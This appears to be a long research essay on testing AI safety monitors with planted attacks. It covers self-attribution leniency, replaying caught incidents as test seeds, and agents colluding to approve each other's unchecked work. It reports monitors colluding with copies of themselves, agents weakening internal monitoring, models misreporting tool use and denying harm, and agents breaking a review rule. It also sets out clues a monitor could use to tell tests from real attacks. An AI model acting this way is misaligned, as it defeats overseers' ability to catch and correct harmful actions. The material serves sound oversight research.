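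A scheming test also has to give the acting model a motive and an opportunity, which is why it includes contradictory instructions and threats. A planted attack only has to show that another model did something harmful. The engineer in the earlier example added a backdoor to a real transcript of an ordinary job, with no memo or threat. Such a transcript would lack most of the clues that made the 2025 attempt at disguise fail.

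The judges in several of these studies read finished transcripts, as a monitor does, but they had to separate tests from ordinary use. Harmful content is a strong clue for that task, but it doesn't help separate planted attacks from real ones, since both are harmful. Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other and found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently judged harmful requests from real users to be less realistic than ordinary coding work. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this tendency. A monitor with this tendency would mistake many real attacks for tests and, if it wanted to look good, report them, which is what deterrence needs. So a high AUROC for separating tests from ordinary use doesn't show that planted attacks have failed, and developers shouldn't rush to remove this suspicion from models.

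Placeholder names, overly tidy code and contradictory tool results would give away a planted attack as readily as any other test. Inserting the attack into a real transcript removes most of these clues but leaves a mismatch where the fabricated part begins, much like the badly placed weapons that airport screeners noticed. Differences in style could reveal that mismatch. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts of real work and found that which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. All the judges thought that transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most like real use. The differences between model families remained when the researchers replaced up to nine of the final messages with another model's. The monitor might therefore notice the switch if the engineer writes the attack with a different model from the policy model.

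A copy of the policy model could be especially good at telling planted attacks from real ones, because it would know how it writes. The little evidence available doesn't support this. On one scenario, Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 judge audits of both models. The two differed greatly in their ability to spot audits, but whose transcript they were reading made no notable difference. With ten audits of each model, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

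Memory would help a monitor spot planted attacks. Fan and colleagues found that a model with a record of earlier interactions was 2.55 times as likely to recognise an evaluation. Kissane and colleagues tried giving a judge one audit among many real transcripts, but dropped the method because the judge could pick the odd one out, for example by its length. A monitor that reads its queue in batches could do the same with a planted attack, so giving it each transcript separately, with no memory of the others, is safer.

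The figures for how acting models respond to tests apply least well to monitors. Fable 5.2's drop from 34 to 7 per cent measures how often it gave in to a temptation, and a monitor that reads a transcript faces a different temptation. A monitor that recognises a planted attack may also still fail the test. The OpenAI study of warnings suggests how this might happen to an honest monitor. It could notice that an attack is fabricated, guess that the developers are checking for false alarms, and give the attack a low score because nothing harmful really happened. The developers would record a miss and might suspect collusion. They could avoid some of this by telling the monitor to report every attack, including any that looks staged.

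### An experiment that would settle it

Testing whether a monitor can tell planted attacks from real ones requires real attacks, meaning harmful actions that a policy model took without anyone staging them. Companies have caught some. For each real attack, an engineer who has seen only a short description of it would fabricate an attack of the same type in a similar transcript. The monitor would then read one transcript at a time, with no memory of the others, and estimate the probability that the attack is real. Pairs of real attacks would serve as a check, as they did for Kissane and colleagues, to show whether some kinds of real attack look fake anyway.

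Since the monitor might hide its ability to tell planted attacks from real ones, the developers should also train a copy of it on labelled examples of both, rewarding it for right answers, and test it on new ones. If the trained copy still can't tell them apart, the original probably can't either. The developers would have to keep the copy away from the working system, because they would have trained it to spot their planted attacks.

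The AUROC alone would be a poor summary of the results. A colluding monitor doesn't need to classify every attack correctly. It needs a few real attacks that it can be sure about. With 100 plants for every real attack, as in the worked example, the odds that an attack is real become even only at a likelihood ratio of 100. Suppose that the monitor's sense of realism follows two bell curves of equal width, one for plants and one for real attacks, with their centres *d* standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At a score of *x* standard deviations above the average plant, the likelihood ratio is

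exp(*d* × *x* − *d*²/2).

Setting this equal to 100 gives the score at which the odds are even. The upper tail of the real attacks' curve then gives the share of real attacks above that score.

| AUROC for planted against real attacks | Real attacks with at least even odds of being real |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | practically none |
| 0.76 | 0.002% |
| 0.89 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |

The values come from studies that compared tests with ordinary use, and are only illustrative here. An AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a win rate of about 33 per cent, roughly what the coding audits reached with real resources. On these assumptions, plants of that quality would easily be good enough, and further work on their realism would be wasted.

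One conspicuous clue breaks the assumptions. In the worked example, half of the real attacks used a live password, but only one plant in 200 did. If that is the only difference, an attack that uses a live password is as likely to be real as planted. This applies to half of all real attacks, even though the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.5 − 0.005)/2, or about 0.75, which looks reassuring in the table. The experimenters should therefore report how many real attacks the monitor can identify while mistaking almost no plants for real ones, and examine any it identifies with confidence.

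They would need many real attacks to do this well. If they had only 20, a clue that appears in 5 per cent of real attacks would be absent from all 20 about 36 per cent of the time.

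## Monitors that judge their own work leniently

Even a realistic planted attack can give a misleading score, because the monitor didn't write it. In use, a monitor may have to judge something it has just written. Khullar and colleagues tested whether this difference matters and found that it depends heavily on how developers ask the monitor for its judgment.

### The same action in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some its own. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate actions in three arrangements. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's turn in a new conversation. In the previous-turn arrangement, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn arrangement, the model wrote the action and rated it in the same reply.

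The tests also differed in where the action came from. On-policy tests use actions the judging model has just produced, while off-policy tests use fixed actions from elsewhere, such as another model or a person. Most planted attacks are off-policy.

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, models fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a public collection of software problems, and rated the fixes for correctness. Automated tests showed which fixes worked. In another task, the researchers added code comments that asked for unsafe shortcuts and supposedly came from the maintainers. They kept only the cases where the model had obeyed, then asked models how risky the result was and whether to approve it. Other tasks included 200 fixed computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and a simulated office where a model could leak confidential documents. Simpler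 tests used essays and multiple-choice questions.

### How far the ratings move

The bug fixes give the clearest result because the right answers are known. In the baseline, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. When the models rated their own fixes, presented as their own, this fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn one. Given one working and one broken fix, a monitor at 0.89 ranks them in the wrong order 11 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in the baseline.

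Ratings of broken fixes went up, while ratings of working ones changed much less. Suppose the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, one for working fixes and one for broken ones, and a company sets its threshold so that the monitor flags 1 per cent of working fixes. At an AUROC of 0.99, the monitor flags 83 per cent of the broken ones. If only the curve for broken fixes then shifts, lowering the AUROC to 0.89, the monitor flags just 28 per cent of them at the same threshold.

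In one of the security settings, this self-attribution bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed an injected instruction. If the honest monitor in the worked example had the same bias, its miss rate would rise from 5 to 25 per cent, and the chance that at least one of three real attacks gets through from 14 to 58 per cent.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when the leak was presented as the model's own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the other direction. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a forerunner of the study, models that the researchers had forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20 per cent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

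Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Plants that someone else wrote

On a fixed set of bug fixes that the monitor had not written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the two arrangements that presented the fix as the monitor's own. A developer who tested the monitor only on these fixes would not notice its leniency. This problem is separate from planted attacks looking fake, since a monitor could believe a planted attack was real and still judge it more strictly than its own work. Planting more attacks would give a more precise miss rate for planted attacks, but would not show how often the monitor misses attacks in its own work.

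The paper describes this comparison inconsistently. The text gives Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own fixes and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.89 could come from using two different monitors. The drop from the baseline doesn't have this problem, because the models were rating their own fixes in the baseline too. Khullar and colleagues also compared many pairs of models and found the bias concentrated in cases when the judge and author were the same model.

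Off-policy tests can still reveal the bias. Ratings in the 200 computer-use scenarios shifted noticeably even though the models hadn't taken the actions. This bias alone could therefore make a monitor fail to flag planted attacks, without any collusion, if testers presented the attacks as its own earlier output. The results for fixed essays are harder to interpret. The paper's text describes shifts in the models' own favour as more common, but a ranking in its appendix lists seven of the ten models as harsher on essays presented as their own.

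Testers can try to make a plant look like the monitor's own work by inserting it into one of the monitor's earlier turns, a technique called prefilling, but some models can tell. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models fabricated earlier turns that expressed harmless preferences, such as blockbuster games over indie games, and asked whether the text was theirs. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions that contradicted its real preferences, and never denied writing a turn that was its own.

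Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of inserted turns that described seriously misaligned actions. Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly, so they couldn't check how often it would have disowned those. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. When the researchers only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned the inserted turns, so a tester who relies on models to object unprompted will overestimate how convincing the inserted turns are.

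A better option is to get the monitor to produce the bad action, as Khullar and colleagues did with the maintainers' comments. This gives on-policy cases with a known flaw. But it only works for actions the model will take when told to, and the model may rate an insecure shortcut leniently because a maintainer seemed to want it.

### Whether it helps to hide the author's name

Khullar and colleagues found that the obvious precaution, not telling the monitor who wrote the action, makes little difference. The average ratings of an insecure patch typically stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt said that the monitor wrote it, said that another model wrote it, or named no author.

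*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no stories, so no judge could recognise a writing style. The researchers labelled some selections "your own selection" and others as another language model's, truthfully or not. The label alone moved the average score by 0.43 points, and who had actually made the selection had no significant effect.

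But 0.43 points is about 7 per cent of the range of that scale, and half a point is 5 per cent of the range in the other study, so the two results are closer than they sound. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and it lowered the scores for feasibility. They say it is unclear whether labels have similar effects where answers can be checked.

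Labels can matter more when a model is deciding whether to change its answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers showed seven models an argument against their answer. On average, the models changed their answer 7.1 percentage points more often when told that they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session.

Anthropic's published test also concerns labels. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model that Claude had written a transcript raised its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The result for Opus 4.6 was similar, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. These results are reassuring about labels, but they don't show what happens when the transcript appears in the model's own earlier turn, where the larger effects occurred.

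### Do models prefer their own answers?

Self-preference is a related bias, in which a model judging several answers favours its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text, and that their preference for it grew when they were trained to recognise it better. A copy of the policy model used as a monitor might therefore be lenient even in a fresh conversation.

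More recent work suggests that much of the measured preference comes from something duller. A model that got a question wrong is often a poor judge of answers to that question, so it may pick its own wrong answer just because it can't tell which is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. If the judge picks that just as often, it isn't favouring itself. Their measure is

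P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer),

with the same better answer as the alternative each time. Uncertainty of this kind accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they reproduced. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong answers 33.5 per cent of the time, but it preferred other models' wrong answers even more often. Some bias survived. Gemma 2 9B kept 22.9 of its original 43.5 percentage points on a set of open-ended questions.

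Chae and colleagues also found no self-preference without labels, after controlling for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. In medicine, however, every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them, and showing or hiding the models' names changed little.

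Choosing between answers is a different task from rating a single action. Khullar and colleagues told a reader of their online post that their baseline ratings showed minimal leniency when monitors judged their own work in a fresh conversation. The reader was puzzled that most judges scored GPT-5's fixes no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the models were poor judges of this material.

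### Fresh conversations and different monitors

Khullar and colleagues say the failures they found are relatively easy to avoid. Developers can copy the transcript and the action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. The company monitors described earlier read transcripts after the fact, so this bias probably affects them much less than it affects a coding agent that reviews its own changes. The bias also affects "confessions", in which developers ask a model about its own behaviour after it finishes a task. These follow-up questions are tempting because they are simple and let the model reuse computation it has already done on the conversation.

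The study was also limited to short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues had few cases of models doing something seriously harmful without heavy prompting. The study doesn't show how strong the bias would be after an agent had done hours of real work.

Starting a new conversation may help less with finding errors in general than with this bias. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model review them. On a score that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, a review in a new session got 28.6 per cent, a single review in the original session got 27.1, and a second review in the original session got 21.7. The single review was not significantly worse than the review in a new session. An earlier version of this small study had claimed a clear difference between those two, but Song withdrew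 the claim after finding that one run's records might not be unedited model output. The experiment may also have missed some of the benefit of a new session because the inserted errors were not Claude's own mistakes.

Using a different model as the monitor avoids the question of self-attribution, but again requires finding one that understands the policy model's work. The medical judges favoured other answers from their own model family about as much as their own, which is a reason to look for a monitor from another developer. But self-review isn't always lenient. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers caught more errors than a reviewer from another family did, but it also rejected 35 per cent of the answers that were already correct. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the outside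 reviewer, so a test that counted only missed errors would have wrongly ranked the self-reviewer higher.

### Telling bias from collusion

Suppose a company finds that its monitor misses more problems in its own work than in other models' work. To find out why, it can vary who wrote the action, where the action appears, and whether the problem is an innocent bug or a harmful act. The explanations make different predictions:

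| Explanation | Another model's work, fresh conversation | Own work, fresh conversation | Own work, own earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Misses both bugs and harmful acts | About the same | About the same |
| Self-attribution bias | Few extra misses | Few extra misses | Extra misses of both kinds |
| Deliberate collusion with copies of itself | Few extra misses | Extra misses, mostly of harmful acts | Extra misses, mostly of harmful acts |

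The existing results look like bias. Khullar and colleagues found leniency towards fixes that simply didn't work, and passing those advances no hidden aim.

Comparing authors requires some care, because one model may write worse code and another may be a stricter judge. The reader who asked about confessions suggested a way around this. Write S(A, B) for the average suspicion that model A assigns to model B's actions. The leniency of two models M and N towards themselves is then

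½ [S(M, N) + S(N, M)] − ½ [S(M, M) + S(N, N)].

Each model appears once as judge and once as author on each side of the formula, so constant differences in strictness and quality cancel. For example, suppose M gives its own actions a suspicion score of 6 and N's an 8, while N gives M's actions a 3 and its own a 5. M's scores on their own look like favouritism, but both models rate N's actions two points more suspicious, so the formula gives zero.

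The comparison between bugs and harmful acts needs a similar correction, because one kind may be easier to spot. Suppose the monitor misses 10 per cent of bugs and 5 per cent of backdoors in another model's work. If it misses 20 and 15 per cent in its own work, both rates have risen by ten points, which suggests bias. Rates of 11 and 30 per cent would be much more worrying, because nearly all the increase would be in missed backdoors. With 100 cases in each of the four groups, the company could detect a difference that large quite easily. But if the monitor colludes on only 5 per cent of the backdoors it recognises in its own work, the company would need about 1,200 cases per group for a 90 per cent chance of noticing. The total, 4,800 cases, is 16 times the worked example's budget.

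Even a clear pattern could have other explanations. A monitor that shares a reward for finished tasks would have a reason to pass harmless bugs as well. A careful colluding monitor could pass some bugs on purpose to look merely biased, or report everything because it recognised the test.

An easy additional check is to ask the monitor to think again. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even when they correct the same errors from an outside source. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the average rate of this blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3 per cent. Those models were correcting errors rather than rating risks, so the method may not work on monitors. If it does, a monitor that reports a backdoor after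 such a neutral prompt probably hadn't been protecting it, since a deliberate colluder would have little reason to reveal the attack.

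## Turning real caught misbehaviour into many tests

A company that catches its policy model in a real attack can replay the transcript to a new monitor, or alter it to make many similar test cases. The policy model wrote the attack itself, in a real project, so the transcript has no placeholder names, simulated command results or passages in an engineer's style. The original attack is called a seed, and the altered copies are its variants.

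### How OpenAI replays past conversations

OpenAI introduced what it called production evaluations in December 2025 and published a larger study in 2026. It wanted to predict how a new model would behave before release, so it replayed a random sample of ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

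1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the familiar kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare it with the prediction.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. To find out whether replays look like tests, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as evaluations. For ordinary evaluations, including coding benchmarks, maths exams and tests for scheming, it did so between 98.9 and 100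 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

The 5.1 per cent comes from an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself, so the earlier replies were in its own style. Nearly all the conversations were also harmless, so the figure is weak evidence of how a replayed attack would look.

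The replays uncovered one new kind of misbehaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues concluded afterwards that an audit of replayed conversations would have found this before release. They know of no other significant new misalignment in that traffic, so the evidence that such audits work comes from one fairly common behaviour.

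The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were off by much more. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall.

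Replaying agents is harder than replaying chats because something has to supply the results of the agents' commands. The researchers had another model simulate these results for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge picked the simulated version as the real one in only 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, when the simulator had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past command results and read-only access to network services.

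A test of a monitor can avoid most of this work because the recorded transcript already contains the command results, and the monitor only has to produce a new verdict. An unaltered replay differs from the original only in small details, if at all, such as an old date.

OpenAI says its random replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Serious attacks are probably rarer than that, so a company that wants to test its monitor on them has to start from the ones it has caught.

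OpenAI did something similar in 2026, after a model that worked on long tasks took unwanted actions during internal use. The company paused access, built tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reads the whole run. It then put the model back into a few of the environments where it had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but gives no counts. It also cautions that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes an October 2026 disclosure that two agents had weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI plans to investigate this with paired evaluations and by resampling how agents continue from the same point.

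### From one incident to many tests

Suppose the company in the worked example catches its policy model adding a fixed-password backdoor while fixing a slow login page. The security team can create variants of this incident in four steps.

The team saves the whole transcript from the company's logs, including instructions, files, command results and failed attempts, so that it doesn't have to guess what led the model to misbehave. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as 108 tests for AI agents. In 12 of the tests, no model repeated the reported harm, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step.

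The team can turn one caught case into many by changing surface details, such as the dates, the names of the project, files and people, or the backdoor's location in the login code. It can also cut the transcript just before the attack and have the policy model continue from there several times. Wang, Alam and colleagues did this with 208 harmful sessions, resampling the harmful step five times in each, and classed only 14 of the sessions as rare slips. Resampling keeps the policy model's own style, but a multi-step attack still needs simulated command results. Most of these agents were also making mistakes, so a model that attacks deliberately might repeat the harmful step less consistently.

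**Each variant needs a check that it is still harmful.** The fixed password is a backdoor in the login code, but the same line may be harmless in a test file that never ships. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked for harm with code that inspected files, database rows and sent mail after each session, rather than relying on the agents' accounts, which can be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

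They also gave nearly every test a matched control that lacks only the hazard. In one test, running a project's test suite wipes the production database, while in the control the suite uses a temporary one. Five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent without it. Matched controls would be just as useful for testing monitors, because a monitor that flags both the backdoor and its harmless control is probably reacting to the login code in general.

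An edit can also make an attack easier to spot. In the same experiments, a note that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm in all five models, while harm still occurred in 83 to 98 per cent of sessions with a neutral note of the same length. A new comment that draws attention to the fixed password could similarly help the monitor, and the team would then overestimate how well the monitor catches the original attack.

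The team adds the variants to the queue of real transcripts one at a time, over weeks. Fifty login backdoors in one afternoon would look like a test even to a monitor that is bad at spotting fabricated transcripts.

### What a hundred variants are worth

A monitor that misses one variant of the login backdoor will probably miss others, so a hundred variants provide much less information than a hundred unrelated attacks.

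Write σ² for the variance of a single result, where a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0. The average of *n* independent results has a variance of σ²/*n*. If every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average becomes

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

Setting this equal to σ²/*m* gives the number of independent cases, *m*, that would be equally informative:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

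With 100 variants and *r* at 0.3, *m* is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more variants barely raises *m*, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3.

A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. If the monitor misses 5 per cent of attacks overall, then after missing one variant it misses another from the same seed about a third of the time (0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95). The company can estimate *r* by reversing this calculation on its own results, but it needs several seeds and a fair number of misses.

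The correlation could also be higher. In experiments by Wang, Alam and colleagues, differences between tests explained 75 per cent of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2 per cent. Those figures are for models taking actions, not monitors, and each rate averages a few runs, which makes results look more alike than single runs would. But if a monitor's misses were that strongly correlated, 100 variants would provide only as much information as 1.3 independent cases.

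The table shows what the worked example's 300 planted attacks are worth when they come from different numbers of seeds.

| Seeds × variants of each | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 300 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 × 100 | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 × 30 | 77 | 31 | 16 |
| 30 × 10 | 158 | 81 | 47 |
| 100 × 3 | 250 | 188 | 136 |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

A second seed therefore usually adds far more information than another batch of variants. Suppose documenting a seed takes 20 hours and making each variant takes one. At a correlation of 0.3, the most efficient number of variants per seed is √(20 × 0.7/0.3), or about seven. With 600 hours, the company could make seven variants from each of 22 seeds, which would be as informative as 55 independent cases. If it spent the same 600 hours making 100 variants from each of five seeds, it would have more than three times as many tests,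 but they would be only as informative as 16 independent cases.

The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is only a rough guide to what we can conclude from a perfect record. If the monitor catches all 100 variants of one seed, treating them as 3.3 independent cases gives an upper bound of about 60 per cent on its miss rate for attacks in general. Depending on how the results are linked, the bound could be anywhere from 30 to over 80 per cent, and even 30 per cent is too high to be reassuring.

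The same 100 variants are quite informative about login backdoors of this kind. The team can also learn which details affect the monitor's verdicts by comparing its verdicts on two versions that differ in one respect. Correlation between the versions helps this comparison because the effects of whatever they share cancel out.

Deterrence depends on the odds that an attack is real, not on how much each test reveals, so correlation between tests doesn't weaken it. But variants of a login backdoor change those odds only for attacks that resemble that backdoor.

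### The attacks that nobody caught

A company that builds tests from attacks its monitor reported is testing the monitor on what it already reports.

Suppose half of real attacks are blatant and half are subtle, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of the blatant ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. It catches half of all attacks. Out of 200 attacks, the company collects 90 blatant seeds and 10 subtle ones. If it replays variants of all 100 to the same monitor, the monitor catches

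0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82 per cent. The variants could be perfectly realistic and the estimate would still be 32 points too high.

There is evidence that tests of acting models have a similar problem. Before its replay study, OpenAI had a set of challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which its models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues checked how well these prompts predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in the next model. For types whose rate changed by at least half, the prompts got the direction right in 7 of 13 cases, and random replays did so in 12 of 13. The comparison is a little unfair to the prompts, because three of their six misses were ties in which neither model failed any prompt. Even so, prompts chosen because older models had failed on them were a poor guide to how newer models behaved across all conversations.

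The company can correct for some of this by giving the subtle seeds more weight. In the example, each subtle seed should count nine times as much as a blatant one, because the monitor was nine times less likely to catch it. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for rare failures, where testers oversample risky conversations and then adjust for the oversampling. But to set these weights, the company needs an outside estimate of how often the monitor catches subtle attacks, which is what it was trying to find out.

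Weighting cannot make up for attacks that the monitor never reports. If a monitor colludes whenever it sees a particular signal, none of the seeds it contributes will contain that signal, and the company could make thousands of variants without including it once.

A better answer is to collect seeds that the company found without relying on its main monitor. An employee may notice missing files, a customer may complain, an engineer may find a strange line of code months later, or another monitor may catch the attack. The company should record how it found each seed and whether its main monitor had flagged the attack at the time. If the main monitor flagged 18 of 20 attacks found by other means, that is much better evidence than 18 successes on attacks it had reported itself.

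Cases found by people or by luck are also a biased sample, since staff tend to notice blatant damage. Reading transcripts at random avoids this bias but turns up few rare attacks, so the realistic choice for most companies is to combine several biased sources.

### Traces of editing

Altering a real transcript can damage the realism that made it valuable. If the team renames a file in the code but not in an error message, the mismatch reveals the edit. Editing can also leave traces that the editor can't see. In the study of inserted text discussed earlier, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that a common testing tool had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its judgements about who had written the messages, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

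Anthropic's models became much better at recognising reasoning as foreign when a different model had rephrased it. Detection fell when the writing model was first shown examples of the target's own responses. This is a reason to resample from the policy model rather than ask another model for a paraphrase.

To keep a colluding monitor from telling variants apart from real attacks by signs of editing, the company would have to pass all its traffic through the same editing step, for example by replacing every name before the monitor reads anything. Real attacks would then carry the same traces as variants, although the monitor would lose any information the names carried. Editing only some harmless transcripts would stop a monitor from flagging everything that looks edited, but real attacks would still be unedited, so a colluding monitor could stay silent on harmful transcripts that show no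 signs of editing.

### Few seeds, and most of them accidents

A company may have caught only two or three serious attacks, but public incidents can supply more. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 199 suitable incidents, 136 of them from the first ten months of 2026, and built their tests for $3.28 each.

But most of the harm in those reports was accidental. Of 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with the live site. These incidents are useful for estimating how often a monitor misses problems unintentionally. They are less useful for detecting collusion, because a monitor that would cover up another model's sabotage may have no reason to hide a careless deletion.

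Adding attacks demonstrated by researchers greatly changes the mix. In the same catalogue, 76 of 89 demonstrated attacks used prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads, compared with only two of the 72 incidents in real use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which analyses 336 public records, also found that the type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in agents' behaviour. A test set built from public reports therefore partly reflects what people choose to publish.

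Public incidents may also be in the monitor's training data. When Wang, Alam and colleagues showed three models the opening of each test, the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108 tests. Agents caused harm in 7 of those 12 tests and in 48 of the other 96. There is therefore no sign that recognition made the agents more careful, but 12 tests are too few to rule it out. A monitor would probably recognise more incidents, because it reads the harmful step as well as the opening.

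Changing names and settings makes an incident harder to recognise, and a company can reserve its own unpublished incidents for the most important tests. But it may have very few incidents of the kind it needs, and variants of the same incident are not independent. If a company makes 50 variants of each of two caught backdoors, and results for variants of the same backdoor have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 tests provide about as much information as six independent cases.

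## Agents that learn to approve each other's unchecked work

A planted attack usually tests a monitor that has no history with the model it checks. Agents that review each other's work over many rounds develop one, and in experiments from 2026 they gradually stopped checking, openly and without being told to.

### A rule the agents could not satisfy

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) describe the first of these experiments in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. In each of ten episodes, two agents running on the same model do separate tasks, such as testing code or searching a database. They then exchange five rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The pair earns 10 points each time an agent accepts correct work or rejects faulty work. Afterwards, each agent learns whether its verdict was right and writes a private note, which stays in its memory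 along with everything else from the episode.

An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the partner's complete log of tool calls. But each message is limited to 200 characters, so five rounds carry about 1,000 characters, while the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000. The complete log never arrives, so the rule requires the agent to reject the work.

An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept anyway. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one collusive episode in 93.6 per cent of trajectories across ten models, where a trajectory is one pair's run of ten episodes. According to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, both agents accepted in 66 per cent of all episodes, and joint acceptance became the settled pattern in 79 per cent of cases.

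Pairs came to approve each other's unchecked work in different ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually bargained openly, agreeing in their messages that both should accept because the log wouldn't fit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent more often accepted first and earned the points, and the other followed. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same conclusion without discussing it.

### Why blind approval pays

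If the log is missing and the partner's work is right with probability *p*, accepting it earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting scores higher whenever *p* is above one half. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, gets about 87 per cent of its tasks right. Accepting its work unread therefore earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent that obeys the rule and rejects the work learns after about 87 per cent of these episodes that its verdict was wrong.

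An obvious fix is to punish agents for accepting faulty work. Let a right verdict earn 1 point and a wrong rejection cost 1, and let a wrong acceptance cost 1 + *λ*, where *λ* is the extra penalty. Accepting without the log is then better on average if

*p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*) > (1 − *p*) − *p*,

which simplifies to

*λ* < (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

Rejection is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds about 11 at *p* = 0.87, or 36 at *p* = 0.95. The penalty must therefore grow as the agents get better at their tasks.

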